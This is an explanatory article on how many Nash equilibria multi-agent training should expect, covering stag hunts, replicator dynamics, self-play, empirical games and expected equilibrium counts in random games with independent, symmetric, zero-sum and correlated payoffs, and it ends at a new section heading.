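# How many equilibria should multi-agent training expect? Random-game counts and mutation-like exploration

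## What is an equilibrium, and which game is a training run playing?

In multi-agent training, several learning programs improve at the same time by playing with or against each other. Each program, or agent, follows a policy, which is a rule that turns what the agent observes into a choice of action. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent earns more reward. That reward also depends on what the other agents do, so each agent's improvement changes what counts as good play for the others. The agents have a reason to stop changing only when none of them can gain by changing its policy alone, a situation game theorists call an equilibrium.

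A game may have one equilibrium or thousands. Agents can behave quite differently at different equilibria of the same game, cooperating at one and not at another, so the number of equilibria is a natural first guess at how many kinds of behaviour a training set-up could produce. How good that guess is depends on what is counted as an equilibrium and which game the agents are playing, and people often leave both vague.

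### The stag hunt

A normal-form game is a table that lists the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff every player receives for every combination of strategies. A player can use a pure strategy, which means picking one strategy, or a mixed strategy, which means picking at random with fixed probabilities. The strategies that a mixed strategy plays with positive probability form its support. A combination of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could get a higher payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

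In the game below, two players each choose A or B. The numbers are the row player's payoffs. The game is symmetric, so the column player faces the same choices and payoffs.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | 4 | 0 |
| Play B | 3 | 2 |

This game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who need each other to catch a stag, though any one of them could leave to chase a hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) sets the payoff at 4 for hunting the stag together, 0 for hunting it alone, and 3 for hunting hare whatever the other hunter does. He also describes a variant in which the hare is worth more to a hunter who has no competitor for it. The table uses that variant, with A for stag and B for hare.

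If the other player chooses A, then A earns 4 and B earns 3, so both playing A is an equilibrium. If the other chooses B, then B earns 2 and A earns 0, so both playing B is also an equilibrium. One playing A and the other B is not, because the player choosing A earns 0 and would switch. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the other player chooses A with probability p, then A earns 4p on average and B earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. These are equal at p = 2/3, so when both players choose A two thirds of the time, each earns 8/3 and neither can do better by changing. According to the survey *Evolutionary games on graphs*, every symmetric two-strategy game in which each strategy is the best reply to itself has two pure equilibria and one mixed.

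Both players prefer the A equilibrium, which gives them twice the payoff of the B equilibrium. But A is the better choice only if a player expects the other to choose it more than two thirds of the time. Against an opponent who tosses a coin, a player gets an average payoff of 2 from A and 2.5 from B. A is called payoff dominant and B risk dominant, terms that Sandholm (2007) explains in *Evolutionary Game Theory*.

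### Equilibria, rest points and where learning ends up

Describing what learners do in this game requires a rule for how their strategies change. The most studied is the replicator dynamics, under which a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Biologists interpret this as natural selection, and economists can interpret it as people imitating whoever does better. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) point to work that formally connects the replicator dynamics with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. When the dynamics describe a single learner, a strategy's share is the probability that the learner plays it.

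Let x be the share of A. In the stag hunt A earns 4x and B earns 2 + x, and the rule becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 2).

The right-hand side is zero at x = 0, x = 2/3 and x = 1. These rest points match the three Nash equilibria exactly, but that isn't always the case. If two separate learners play each other, one choosing A with probability x and the other with probability y, then x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(3y − 2), y changes at the rate y(1 − y)(3x − 2), and there are five rest points. At the two extra ones, one learner always plays A and the other always plays B. Neither is a Nash equilibrium, because the A player earns 0 and would earn 2 by switching. The learners still don't change, because the replicator dynamics change a strategy's probability in proportion to its current value, so, as Sandholm puts it, "unused strategies always remain so".

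A rest point is stable if the dynamics return to it after a small disturbance. All-A and all-B are stable, but the mixed equilibrium at x = 2/3 is unstable. Starting from x = 0.68, the share of A rises to 1, and starting from x = 0.65, it falls to 0. A population that starts with equal numbers of A and B is below two-thirds, so it always ends at all-B.

| What one counts | One population | Two separate learners |
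|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibria | 3 | 3 |
| Rest points | 3 | 5 |
| Stable rest points | 2 | 2 |
| Outcomes from an even start | 1 | 1 |

So this game could reasonably be said to have five, three, two or one equilibria. The last count matters most to someone who trains agents, and in this game the one outcome it includes is the worse of the two stable ones.

The folk theorem of evolutionary game theory connects the counts. *Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025) gives a version with four parts. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the replicator dynamics. A rest point is a Nash equilibrium if it is stable, if it is interior (all strategies are present), or if a path that began with all strategies present converges to it. The converses fail. For example, the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt is a Nash equilibrium but is not stable.

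The last part of the theorem covers only learning paths that settle, so it doesn't guarantee that learning finds a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes for winning and losing, the only Nash equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Under the replicator dynamics, a population that starts anywhere else with all three moves in play circles that point forever. Sandholm compares four other learning rules on the same game, and all four lead to the equilibrium from every start. The payoffs alone therefore determine the number of Nash equilibria, while the other three counts also depend on the learning rule. The difference can be large even between rules that agree on which points are stable. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* cites a result of Golman and Page that the set of starting points leading to a given equilibrium can, in extreme cases, be arbitrarily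 small under one rule and arbitrarily large under another.

### Self-play and population-based training

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, list Go, chess, poker and video games among its successes. In the simplest version, the opponent is always the latest copy. In the stag hunt, this puts the same x on both sides, so the run behaves like the single population and cannot reach the mismatched rest points with one A player and one B player. A learner that starts with even odds faces a copy with even odds, so it does better with B, and B remains the best reply as both shift towards it. In rock-paper-scissors, the same method cycles, because paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors. Zhang and colleagues describe a general limit of self-play,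 which works well when strategies can be ranked from weak to strong but can cycle when they cannot. The usual remedy is to keep old versions as opponents. The trainer may draw on all of them equally, on only the recent ones, or more often on those that still beat the learner.

Population-based training trains many agents together and occasionally replaces weak ones with slightly altered copies of strong ones. The agents often play against one another too, so each has to cope with a range of styles, not just its own latest habits. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, offer a reason why such variety helps. They picture a game as a spinning top, with skill along the upright axis and, at each level of skill, a ring of strategies that beat each other in cycles. They prove that a wide class of games has this shape, and check it on nine. The wider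 the ring, the more opponents a learner needs to get past it instead of cycling within it. All nine games are zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), so the argument has little bearing on a stag hunt, where the problem is that one of the two stable outcomes is poor.

### Actions, policies, or a table of trained policies

In the stag hunt above, each player acts once and receives a payoff. Most training environments last many steps, so an agent chooses a policy for the whole episode. The game over whole policies also has a payoff table in principle, but it is enormous. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives a formula for the number of deterministic policies in repeated games. With two players and two moves each, a player who remembers only the previous round has 16 such policies to choose from, and one who remembers two rounds has 65,536.

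The two tables need not have the same number of equilibria. Skyrms works through an example that starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so the game over actions has a single equilibrium. Now suppose each round leads to another with probability 0.6, and players choose between two policies. One always defects, and the other, called Trigger, cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for good. Two Trigger players average 7.5 each, and two defectors average 5. When a defector meets a Trigger player, the defector averages 7 and the Trigger player 4. Each policy is now the best reply to itself, so the game over policies is a stag hunt with three equilibria, although the rules and moves are the same as before.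 Two of the equilibria are pure, and the mixed one is also at two thirds, this time two thirds Trigger.

Nobody can write out the full payoff table for neural policies, because there are infinitely many policies and no formula gives their payoffs. Instead, researchers take a finite set of trained policies, have them play each other many times, and enter the average result in each cell. Wellman and colleagues call this an empirical game. In their running example, three bidders in a series of auctions each use one of three bidding rules. Symmetry reduces the 27 combinations to ten distinct ones, and 10,000 simulations of each produce a table with one pure equilibrium, in which all three bidders use the most cautious rule. They also describe a table of 56 snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero from different stages of training, with win rates as payoffs. A row can also represent a style of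 play that the analyst identifies from the agents' behaviour, rather than an individual network, as in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025).

An empirical game has sampling error and omits every policy that nobody trained. If all the saved policies from a stag-hunt run play B, the table has one row, one column and one equilibrium, and A is missing. The table also changes as training adds to it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with double oracle, a method that solves the current table, finds the best reply to the solution and adds that reply as a new strategy. Starting from rock alone, the method adds paper, and the solution changes to pure paper. It then adds scissors, and the solution becomes one-third each of rock, paper and scissors. At the first two stages, the table had an equilibrium that was not an equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. Any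 count of a training run's equilibria therefore needs to specify the table and, for an empirical game, the policies in it.

### Why count the equilibria of random games?

A large game is hard to survey even when its payoffs are known. *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that the typical number of Nash equilibria rises quickly with the number of strategies, and that the number of qualitatively different games rises exponentially. Theorists have therefore turned to random games, where they draw the payoffs from a probability distribution, hold them fixed, and ask how many equilibria the game has on average. *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices* (Duong and Han, 2024) justifies this approach partly by its realism, since fluctuating environments and incomplete information make real payoffs uncertain.

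For two strategies, we can calculate the average number of equilibria by hand. In a symmetric game with independent random payoffs, A and B each have an independent one-half chance of being the best reply to themselves. In a quarter of games both are, which gives three equilibria, as in the stag hunt. In another quarter neither is, which also gives three equilibria, two in which the players choose differently and one mixed. In the remaining half, one strategy is better whatever the other player does, so there is a single equilibrium. The average is therefore two, and it is not unusual for a game to have three, as the stag hunt does.

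Random games thus serve as a baseline. If a real game had hundreds of equilibria where random tables of its size had a handful, one would look for the structure that produced them. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, also use random games for prediction. Since any game's table is a possible draw from an ensemble of random games, they argue, the ensemble lets one predict in advance how learning in that game will behave. That premise holds for every game, but the prediction is only as good as the game is typical of the ensemble. Many of the games people train agents on are not typical. For example, independent random payoffs give no reason to expect the progression of skill levels along the vertical axis of Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top. Galla and Farmer partly address this problem by matching the ensemble to the game in one respect, the correlation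 between the two players' payoffs.

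## How many equilibria does a game with unrelated random payoffs have?

In the simplest kind of random game, every payoff is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The two players' payoffs in an outcome are then unrelated, so the payoff correlation κ is zero. Such a game has one pure equilibrium on average, whatever its size, but the average number of mixed equilibria grows exponentially with the number of strategies.

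### Pure equilibria

Suppose n players have m strategies each, which makes m^n possible outcomes. An outcome is a pure equilibrium if each player's strategy gives the highest of the m payoffs available to that player while the others' strategies stay fixed. Each of the m payoffs is equally likely to be the highest, so this holds for one player with probability 1/m. Because the payoffs are independent, it holds for all n players with probability m^(−n). The mean number of pure equilibria is therefore m^n × m^(−n) = 1. This calculation depends only on how the payoffs rank, so any continuous distribution gives the same mean.

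The number of pure equilibria averages one but varies from game to game. As the game grows, the distribution of this number approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the usual distribution for a count of rare events that have very many chances to occur. The probability of k pure equilibria tends to e^(−1)/k!, so about 37% of large games have none, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more.

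The reason is easy to see with two players. Two pure equilibria cannot share a row or a column, because a player has only one best reply to each opposing strategy. But any two outcomes in different rows and columns are both equilibria with probability m^(−4), as if they were independent. There are m²(m − 1)²/2 such pairs, so the expected number of pairs of equilibria tends to 1/2, the Poisson value. Extending the count to larger sets gives the exact chance that a game has no pure equilibrium, which is 12.5% with two strategies each, 21% with three and 33% with ten, so the limit is already a fair guide for a ten-by-ten game.

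Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019) trace the history of this result in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*. Goldberg, Goldman and Newman showed in 1968 that the chance of at least one pure equilibrium in a two-player game tends to 1 − 1/e, and Dresher extended this to any fixed number of players in 1970. Powers obtained the full Poisson limit in 1990 for games where at least two players have many strategies. Stanford gave an exact formula for finite games in 1995. In 2000, Rinott and Scarsini covered the case where the number of players grows instead.

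All of this assumes that no two payoffs are equal. Amiet and colleagues show that allowing ties can change the count greatly. In their games, N players have two strategies each, and two independently drawn payoffs tie with probability α. The probability that a player cannot gain by switching from a given outcome rises from 1/2 to (1 + α)/2, so the mean number of pure equilibria is 2^N × ((1 + α)/2)^N = (1 + α)^N. If every payoff is +1 or −1 with equal chance, α is 1/2, and a game with 15 players has about 438 pure equilibria on average. In nearly all of them, at least one player is indifferent between strategies. Equilibria in which every player would lose by switching become rarer as players are added, and with 15 players, there is on average about one per 33,000 games. A game whose rewards are only wins and losses may therefore have many pure equilibria, few of which give every player a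 firm reason to stay.

### Two strategies each

In a two-by-two game, each player has a best reply to each of the other's two strategies, which gives four best replies and 16 equally likely patterns. In two of these patterns, one player always wants to match strategies and the other to mismatch them, so there is no pure equilibrium. Another two patterns have two pure equilibria, at opposite corners of the payoff table, and the remaining twelve have one. The probabilities of zero, one and two pure equilibria are therefore 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8.

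A mixed equilibrium exists in the circular games and in those with two pure equilibria, which together make up a quarter of all games. The average number of equilibria, pure and mixed, is therefore 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. Seven games in eight have exactly one equilibrium, and the rest have three. Symmetric games have a higher average of two because both players share one payoff table.

### McLennan's formula

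For larger games, the natural way to count equilibria is by the players' supports. *The Expected Number of Nash Equilibria of a Normal Form Game* (McLennan, 2005) gives the mean number of equilibria on any chosen supports, for any number of players, as a product of two quantities. The first is the expected number of fully mixed equilibria in the smaller game left after deleting every strategy outside the supports. The second is, in effect, the probability that such an equilibrium remains an equilibrium when the deleted strategies are restored, which requires that none of them gives its player a higher payoff than the equilibrium does.

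McLennan draws each player's list of payoffs uniformly from the surface of a sphere. This is equivalent to drawing the payoffs from a normal distribution and rescaling each player's list, which doesn't change anyone's best reply. With two players, we can work out both quantities fairly directly.

In a smaller game where each player has k strategies, a fully mixed equilibrium requires the column player's probabilities to make the row player indifferent between all k rows. This gives a set of linear equations with one solution, which is a valid mixed strategy only if all k weights have the same sign. Reversing the sign of the row player's payoffs in one column reverses the sign of that column's weight. Since normally distributed payoffs are as likely to be positive as negative, every pattern of signs is equally likely, and all k weights have the same sign with probability 2 × 2^(−k) = 2^(1−k).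 The same holds for the other player, so a fully mixed equilibrium exists with probability 4^(1−k). For k = 2, this is the 1/4 found above.

Now bring back the unused strategies. If each player has N strategies in total, N − k of them must all pay less than the equilibrium does. Call the probability of this R for one player. There are C(N, k) ways for each player to choose k strategies out of N, which gives

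mean number of equilibria with k strategies each = C(N, k)² × 4^(1−k) × R².

With one unused strategy, R is 1/2, because that strategy's payoff is equally likely to be above or below the equilibrium payoff. Each additional unused strategy lowers R, but by less than half, because an equilibrium payoff that exceeds one unused strategy's payoff is more likely to exceed the others too. For k = 2 and two unused strategies, R is 0.304, whereas halving twice would give 0.25.

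A three-by-three game has 1.625 equilibria on average. Pure equilibria contribute 1 to this mean. Each of the nine ways to choose two strategies for each player contributes 1/4 × (1/2)² = 1/16, or 9/16 in total. The full set of three strategies contributes the remaining 1/16.

### Growth with the number of strategies

The number of possible supports is largest when k is half of N, but each extra strategy cuts the chance of a fully mixed equilibrium by a factor of four, so the expected number of equilibria peaks at a k somewhat below half of N. At N = 10 the formula gives on average 1 pure equilibrium, 1.9 equilibria with two strategies each, 2.4 with three, 2.1 with four and 1.2 with five. Larger supports add about 0.5, for a total of 9.0.

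McLennan and Berg (2005), in *Asymptotic expected number of Nash equilibria of two-player normal form games*, found that for large N, the mean number of equilibria grows like exp(0.2816 N), or by about a third each time both players gain a strategy, and almost all of the equilibria use close to 31.6% of each player's strategies.

The exponential on its own overstates the mean number of equilibria, giving about 17 at N = 10 and 1.3 million at N = 50. Roberts derived the factor that multiplies it, 2.47/√(2N), in *Nash equilibria of Cauchy-random zero-sum and coordination matrix games*. The factor doesn't change the long-run growth rate, but it lowers the mean to about 9 at N = 10 and 320,000 at N = 50. At N = 100, the corrected approximation gives 2.978 × 10^11, which is within 0.2% of the exact value, 2.982 × 10^11.

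The hundreds of billions of equilibria are all much alike in some respects. In *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games*, Berg and Weigt used methods from the physics of disordered materials to study large games. They showed that an equilibrium picked at random almost always gives the two players equal payoffs, and that this payoff is nearly the same from one equilibrium to the next. The strategies differ from one equilibrium to another, however. If the strategies used in two equilibria were independent, the equilibria would have about 10% of all strategies in common (31.6% of 31.6%). Berg calculated in *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games* that the true overlap is larger, because some strategies are more useful than others.

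At a pure equilibrium of a 100-by-100 game, each player receives the best of 100 random draws, about 2.5 standard deviations above the average entry. A typical mixed equilibrium spreads play over roughly a thousand cells of the table and gives each player a far lower payoff. So most equilibria are not ones the players would choose if they could agree on one.

### Is the average game typical?

The mean can mislead when a few games have enormous numbers of equilibria. If 99 games had one equilibrium each and the hundredth had 1,001, the mean would be 11, far above the typical count of one. Two-by-two games show a milder version of this, since their mean is 1.25 but they usually have one equilibrium.

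When counts grow exponentially, the average of the logarithm of the count describes a typical game better than the logarithm of the average, which the McLennan–Berg growth rate describes. The logarithm of the average is always at least as large, so Berg and Weigt treat the mean as an upper bound. They report that the two growth rates differ by no more than 3%. Berg's later calculation of the typical count confirms that it also grows exponentially when payoffs are unrelated.

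A 3% gap in the growth rate compounds as N increases. If the gap were the full 3%, the typical count would be about two thirds of the mean at N = 50, but only a seventieth of it at N = 500. The typical count would still be extremely large, so the qualitative conclusion holds, but the mean should not be used to predict the count in any particular very large game.

The evidence for the typical count is also less secure than that for the mean. McLennan's formula is a theorem, whereas Berg's calculation relies on the replica method, a physics technique with steps that lack a general proof. Berg checked the calculation by listing every equilibrium in 100 random games with N = 18, where the mean is around 65. The count behaved as predicted, but with clear distortions from the small size of the games. Testing much larger games was impractical because the work of listing all equilibria grows like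 2.598^N.

### How far random games are from the maximum

Random games have few equilibria compared with what is possible. Consider a coordination game in which two players each pick one of N strategies and both receive 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Both players mixing equally over the same non-empty set of strategies is an equilibrium, so the game has 2^N − 1 equilibria, one for each set. Quint and Shubik conjectured in the 1990s that no non-degenerate game of this size has more. (Degenerate games, whose payoffs coincide in special ways, can have infinitely many.) The conjecture holds up to N = 5 but fails from N = 6, where von Stengel built a game with 75 equilibria, more than the conjectured maximum of 63.

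*Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2026) gives the current bounds on the maximum number of equilibria. It turns each player's payoff table into a polytope, a many-sided solid in several dimensions. Each equilibrium corresponds to a matched pair of corners, one on each solid, so an upper bound on the number of corners also bounds the number of equilibria. For large N, this upper bound grows like 2.6^N, and the best known construction reaches about 2.414^N equilibria. The mean number in random games grows like 1.325^N.

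| Strategies per player | Mean in random games | Most possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 7 |
| 4 | 2.10 | 15 |
| 5 | 2.69 | 31 |
| 10 | 9.0 | between 2,003 and 4,003 |
| 50 | about 320,000 | more than 10^15 |

That paper's new results concern games in which one player has more strategies than the other. If one player has three strategies and the other has n, the maximum number of equilibria is 2n + 1 when n is 3 or at least 5, so a 3-by-50 game has at most 101. A 4-by-5 game has at most 17, only two more than a 4-by-4 game, although counting corners alone gives a limit of 26. The proof for the 4-by-5 case is a computer search over every relevant pair of solids and every way of matching them up. If one player's strategies stay fixed at d while the other's increase, the maximum grows only as a power of n, roughly n^(d/2), so the number of equilibria can grow exponentially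 only if both players have many strategies.

The largest known counts may have little practical importance. Ickstadt and colleagues call the games that reach them "numerically brittle", because their payoffs need very many accurate digits and small rounding errors destroy equilibria. The coordination game doesn't need such precision. Its equilibria come from the players' shared interest in matching, which is absent when payoffs are independent.

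The maximum number of equilibria also grows with the number of players. For pure equilibria, McLennan (1997), in *The maximal generic number of pure Nash equilibria*, gives the maximum as m^(n−1) for n players with m strategies each. Once everyone else's strategies are fixed, the last player has a single best reply, so each combination of the others' choices allows at most one pure equilibrium. A game with ten players and two strategies each could have 512 pure equilibria, while a random game of that size has one on average.

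Games with more players can also have more fully mixed equilibria. With two players, the indifference conditions are linear and have at most one solution on given supports. With three or more, the conditions involve products of different players' probabilities and can have several solutions. McKelvey and McLennan (1994), in *The maximal number of regular totally mixed Nash equilibria*, found the exact maximum. When each of n players has two strategies, it equals the number of ways to hand back n hats so that nobody gets their own, which is 2 for three players, 9 for four and 1,334,961 for ten. Turocy (2016), in *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players*, gives a three-player example with nine equilibria, two of them fully mixed. All nine persist when the payoffs change slightly.

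### Many equilibria need not make one hard to find

The number of equilibria in a game is largely separate from how hard the game is to solve. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, the standard method for finding one equilibrium of a two-player game, can take exponentially many steps on specially built games that have only one. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, even if every payoff is 0 or 1, which is strong evidence that no method is fast on every game.

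Equilibria are usually easier to find in random games. *Nash Equilibria in Random Games* (Bárány, Vempala and Vetta, 2007) analyses the obvious approach of checking all pure outcomes, then all pairs of supports with two strategies each, and so on with larger supports. The mean number of equilibria doesn't show how often this search will stop early. Large games have one pure equilibrium on average, for example, yet over a third have none. The paper therefore proves that games rarely lack an equilibrium in which each player uses two strategies. For normally distributed payoffs, the chance that a game has none shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by log N. So although nearly all equilibria of a 100-by-100 game use about 32 strategies per player, the search will usually stop at one that uses one or two.

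The short search usually succeeds, but that doesn't guarantee a fast average running time. When it fails, the method falls back on Lemke–Howson, which is guaranteed to finish only within about 2.598^N steps, or 10^41 at N = 100. The failure rate shrinks like 1/log N, which is too slow to offset a limit that large. Bárány and colleagues asked whether some method would be fast on average, with failures included.

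In *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game*, Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues (2025) answered the question for most games in which each payoff is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. When p is large, an equilibrium is easy to find because there are so many. At p = 1/2 and N = 100, for example, both players win in about 2,500 of the 10,000 outcomes, and each of those is a pure equilibrium.

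At intermediate values of p, pure equilibria don't exist often enough to rely on, so the method looks for cycles. It draws a point for every row and column, with an arrow from each strategy to every opposing strategy that wins against it. A closed loop of arrows contains a small set of strategies for each player. If no strategy outside the loop wins against more than one of the opponent's strategies inside it, then the game restricted to the loop's strategies has an equilibrium that is also an equilibrium of the full game. Collevecchio and colleagues show that loops meeting this condition are absent so rarely that the expected running time stays polynomial in N, even though the fallback takes exponential time.

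Two narrow ranges of p remain open, one near 1/N and the other near 1/√N. The original question about normally distributed payoffs is also open. The method also requires the whole payoff table, which an agent that learns only from its own rewards does not have.

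## How do shared or opposed interests change the count?

Training games rarely have unrelated payoffs. Team members usually share one reward, so the correlation κ between their payoffs is +1. In a board game, one side's win is the other's loss, so κ is −1. Self-play usually gives both sides the same choices and payoffs, which makes the game symmetric. Each of these features changes the number of equilibria, and the differences widen quickly as the game grows.

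### Pure equilibria by type of game

Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, list the mean number of pure equilibria for several types of random game with n strategies per player. The row player's payoffs form a table A of independent draws from a continuous distribution, and the type of game determines the column player's table B. (Aᵀ means A with its rows and columns swapped.)

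| Type of game | Column player's payoffs | Mean number of pure equilibria | At n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | B drawn separately | 1 | 1 |
| Symmetric | B = Aᵀ | 2 − 1/n | 1.9 |
| Zero-sum | B = −A | (n!)²/(2n − 1)! | 0.0001 |
| Common interest | B = A | n²/(2n − 1) | 5.3 |

In a common-interest game, an outcome is a pure equilibrium if its payoff is the highest in both its row and its column. If each player has n strategies, the row and column together contain 2n − 1 entries, each equally likely to be the highest. There are n² outcomes, so the mean number of pure equilibria is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. At least one always exists, because neither player can improve on the highest payoff in the table. The number varies little from game to game. With 100 strategies per player, the mean is about 50 and the standard deviation is about 3.5.

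In a zero-sum game, the column player wants the row player's payoff to be low, so an outcome is a pure equilibrium only if its entry is higher than the other n − 1 entries in its column and lower than the other n − 1 in its row. Only (n − 1)!² of the (2n − 1)! possible orderings of these 2n − 1 entries satisfy this, and multiplying that fraction by the n² outcomes gives the formula in the table. A ten-by-ten zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium about once in 9,200 draws. In the other draws, both players have to randomise at equilibrium, and players who take turns switching to their best pure reply end up in a cycle.

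### What a shared policy can reach

The symmetric entry is the sum of two parts. In n of the outcomes, both players use the same strategy. Such an outcome is an equilibrium if the strategy is the best reply to itself, which has probability 1/n. By symmetry, this condition is the same for both players, so these outcomes contribute n × 1/n = 1 to the mean. In the other n(n − 1) outcomes, the players use different strategies, and each strategy must be the best reply to the other. This has probability 1/n², so these outcomes contribute n(n − 1) × 1/n² = 1 − 1/n. Equilibria of this second kind come in mirror-image pairs, because swapping the players turns one into the other.

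If a single policy controls both players and its input doesn't identify which one it is controlling, it can represent a pure equilibrium only if both players use the same strategy. A random symmetric game has one such equilibrium on average, whatever its size. In large games, the number of same-strategy equilibria and the number of mirror-image pairs approach independent Poisson distributions with means 1 and 1/2. About 14% of large random symmetric games therefore have pure equilibria but none that a shared policy can represent.

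A shared policy can always represent some equilibrium, because every finite symmetric game has one in which both players use the same strategy, possibly mixed. That equilibrium may be poor. Suppose two agents each pick one of two tasks, and both receive 1 if they pick different tasks and 0 otherwise. Each agent receives 1 in the two pure equilibria. The best a shared policy can do is have each agent toss its own coin, which gives each an average of 1/2.

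Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove that if all players receive the same payoff and no small change to their shared strategy improves it, then no player can gain by deviating alone, so the strategy is an equilibrium of the full game. They also identify broad classes of games in which a mixed optimum is unstable when players change their strategies at the same time in different directions. In the task example, if one agent moves to picking the first task with probability 0.6 and the other moves to 0.4, they choose different tasks 52% of the time, and this percentage rises as they move further apart.

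A random team game with interchangeable roles shows roughly how often this matters. The team gets the same payoff whether the agents play i and j or j and i. The same kind of calculation as before gives a mean of 1 + n(n − 1)/(2n − 1) pure equilibria, or 5.7 for ten strategies. On average, a shared policy can represent only one of these. In 82% of ten-strategy games of this kind, the team's best outcome requires the agents to act differently. A shared policy would therefore usually rule out the best outcome, unless it receives an input that distinguishes the agents, such as a role label.

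### Symmetric zero-sum games

Competitive self-play often combines symmetry with opposed interests. Rock-paper-scissors does so, and so does chess if a coin toss decides who plays White. The payoff table then satisfies A = −Aᵀ, which means that whatever strategy i gains against j, j loses against i, and every strategy earns zero against itself. (Karelas and colleagues also study games they call antisymmetric, in which B = −Aᵀ but all the entries of A are independent. Payoffs in those games don't sum to zero, so their mean of 1 − 1/n pure equilibria doesn't apply here.)

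A pure equilibrium requires a strategy that beats every other. With independent payoffs, each strategy has an even chance of beating any other, so it beats all n − 1 of them with probability 2^(−(n−1)). At most one strategy can do this, so the probability of a pure equilibrium is n/2^(n−1), which is 75% for three strategies and 2% for ten. The other 25% of three-strategy games are versions of rock-paper-scissors.

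Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, shows that every support with an odd number of strategies has this same probability, 2^(−(n−1)), and that supports with an even number have probability zero. The reasoning resembles McLennan's. Neither player can have an advantage in a symmetric zero-sum game, so all k strategies in the support must earn zero against the equilibrium mixture. The resulting equations always have a nonzero solution when k is odd, but almost never when k is even. For odd k, the k weights in the solution all have the same sign with probability 2^(−(k−1)). Each of the n − k unused strategies then loses to the mixture with probability 1/2, independently of the others because the payoff they have to beat is always zero. Multiplying these probabilities gives 2^(−(n−1)) for every odd k.

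There are 2^(n−1) supports of odd size, so the mean number of equilibria is exactly one. Every game has at least one equilibrium, so almost every game of this type has exactly one. Brandl's result does not require payoffs to be independent or identically distributed. It also covers tables that record only wins and losses, provided no two different strategies draw.

These probabilities help interpret tables of trained policies. In a random table the size of the one with 56 AlphaZero snapshots, the probability that one policy beats all the others is about 1.6 × 10^(−15). If the latest snapshot in a real table beats all the earlier ones, the table is clearly not a typical random draw. The progression of skill levels in Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top model is a much better explanation.

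### Partly aligned interests

Many games lie between pure competition and pure teamwork. Berg and Weigt model them by drawing the two players' payoffs for each outcome from normal distributions with correlation κ. They find that the mean number of pure equilibria in a large N-by-N game scales like N^(2κ/(1+κ)).

A rough calculation gives the same exponent. At a pure equilibrium, each player's payoff must be about as high as the best of N draws, which is around √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Two payoffs with correlation κ both reach that level with probability roughly N^(−2/(1+κ)), and there are N² outcomes where this could happen, so the number of equilibria grows like N^0.67 for κ = 0.5 and shrinks like N^(−2) for κ = −0.5. Correlation affects the number of pure equilibria far more than their payoffs, because the payoff at a typical pure equilibrium is, to a first approximation,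 the same for every κ above −1.

Rinott and Scarsini, in *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games*, found a similar division for games with many players or many strategies. As the game grows, the number of pure equilibria tends to zero if the players' payoffs are negatively dependent and grows without limit if they are positively dependent. In the borderline case, where payoffs are independent, the number approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1.

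The borderline is less sharp in games of moderate size, as a model by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2024), in *Best-response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, makes clear. In each outcome, the column player's payoff equals the row player's with probability p and is an independent draw otherwise. An outcome with a common payoff is an equilibrium with probability 1/(2n − 1), and any other outcome is one with probability 1/n², so the mean is

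p × n²/(2n − 1) + (1 − p).

For any fixed p above zero, the count grows without limit as the number of strategies increases. But a little shared interest makes almost no difference to a small game. At p = 0.1, the count is only 1.4 for ten strategies, compared with 5.9 for a hundred and 51 for a thousand.

The payoff correlation in Mimun and colleagues' model is p, so the model can be compared with Berg and Weigt's. At a correlation of 0.1, the number of pure equilibria grows in proportion to n in Mimun and colleagues' model but only like N^0.18 in Berg and Weigt's. Complete agreement in a tenth of the outcomes therefore produces many more equilibria than slight agreement in all of them. This means the payoff correlation alone can't predict the number of pure equilibria in a particular game, even without estimation noise, which can lower the measured correlation.

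### Counting mixed equilibria as well

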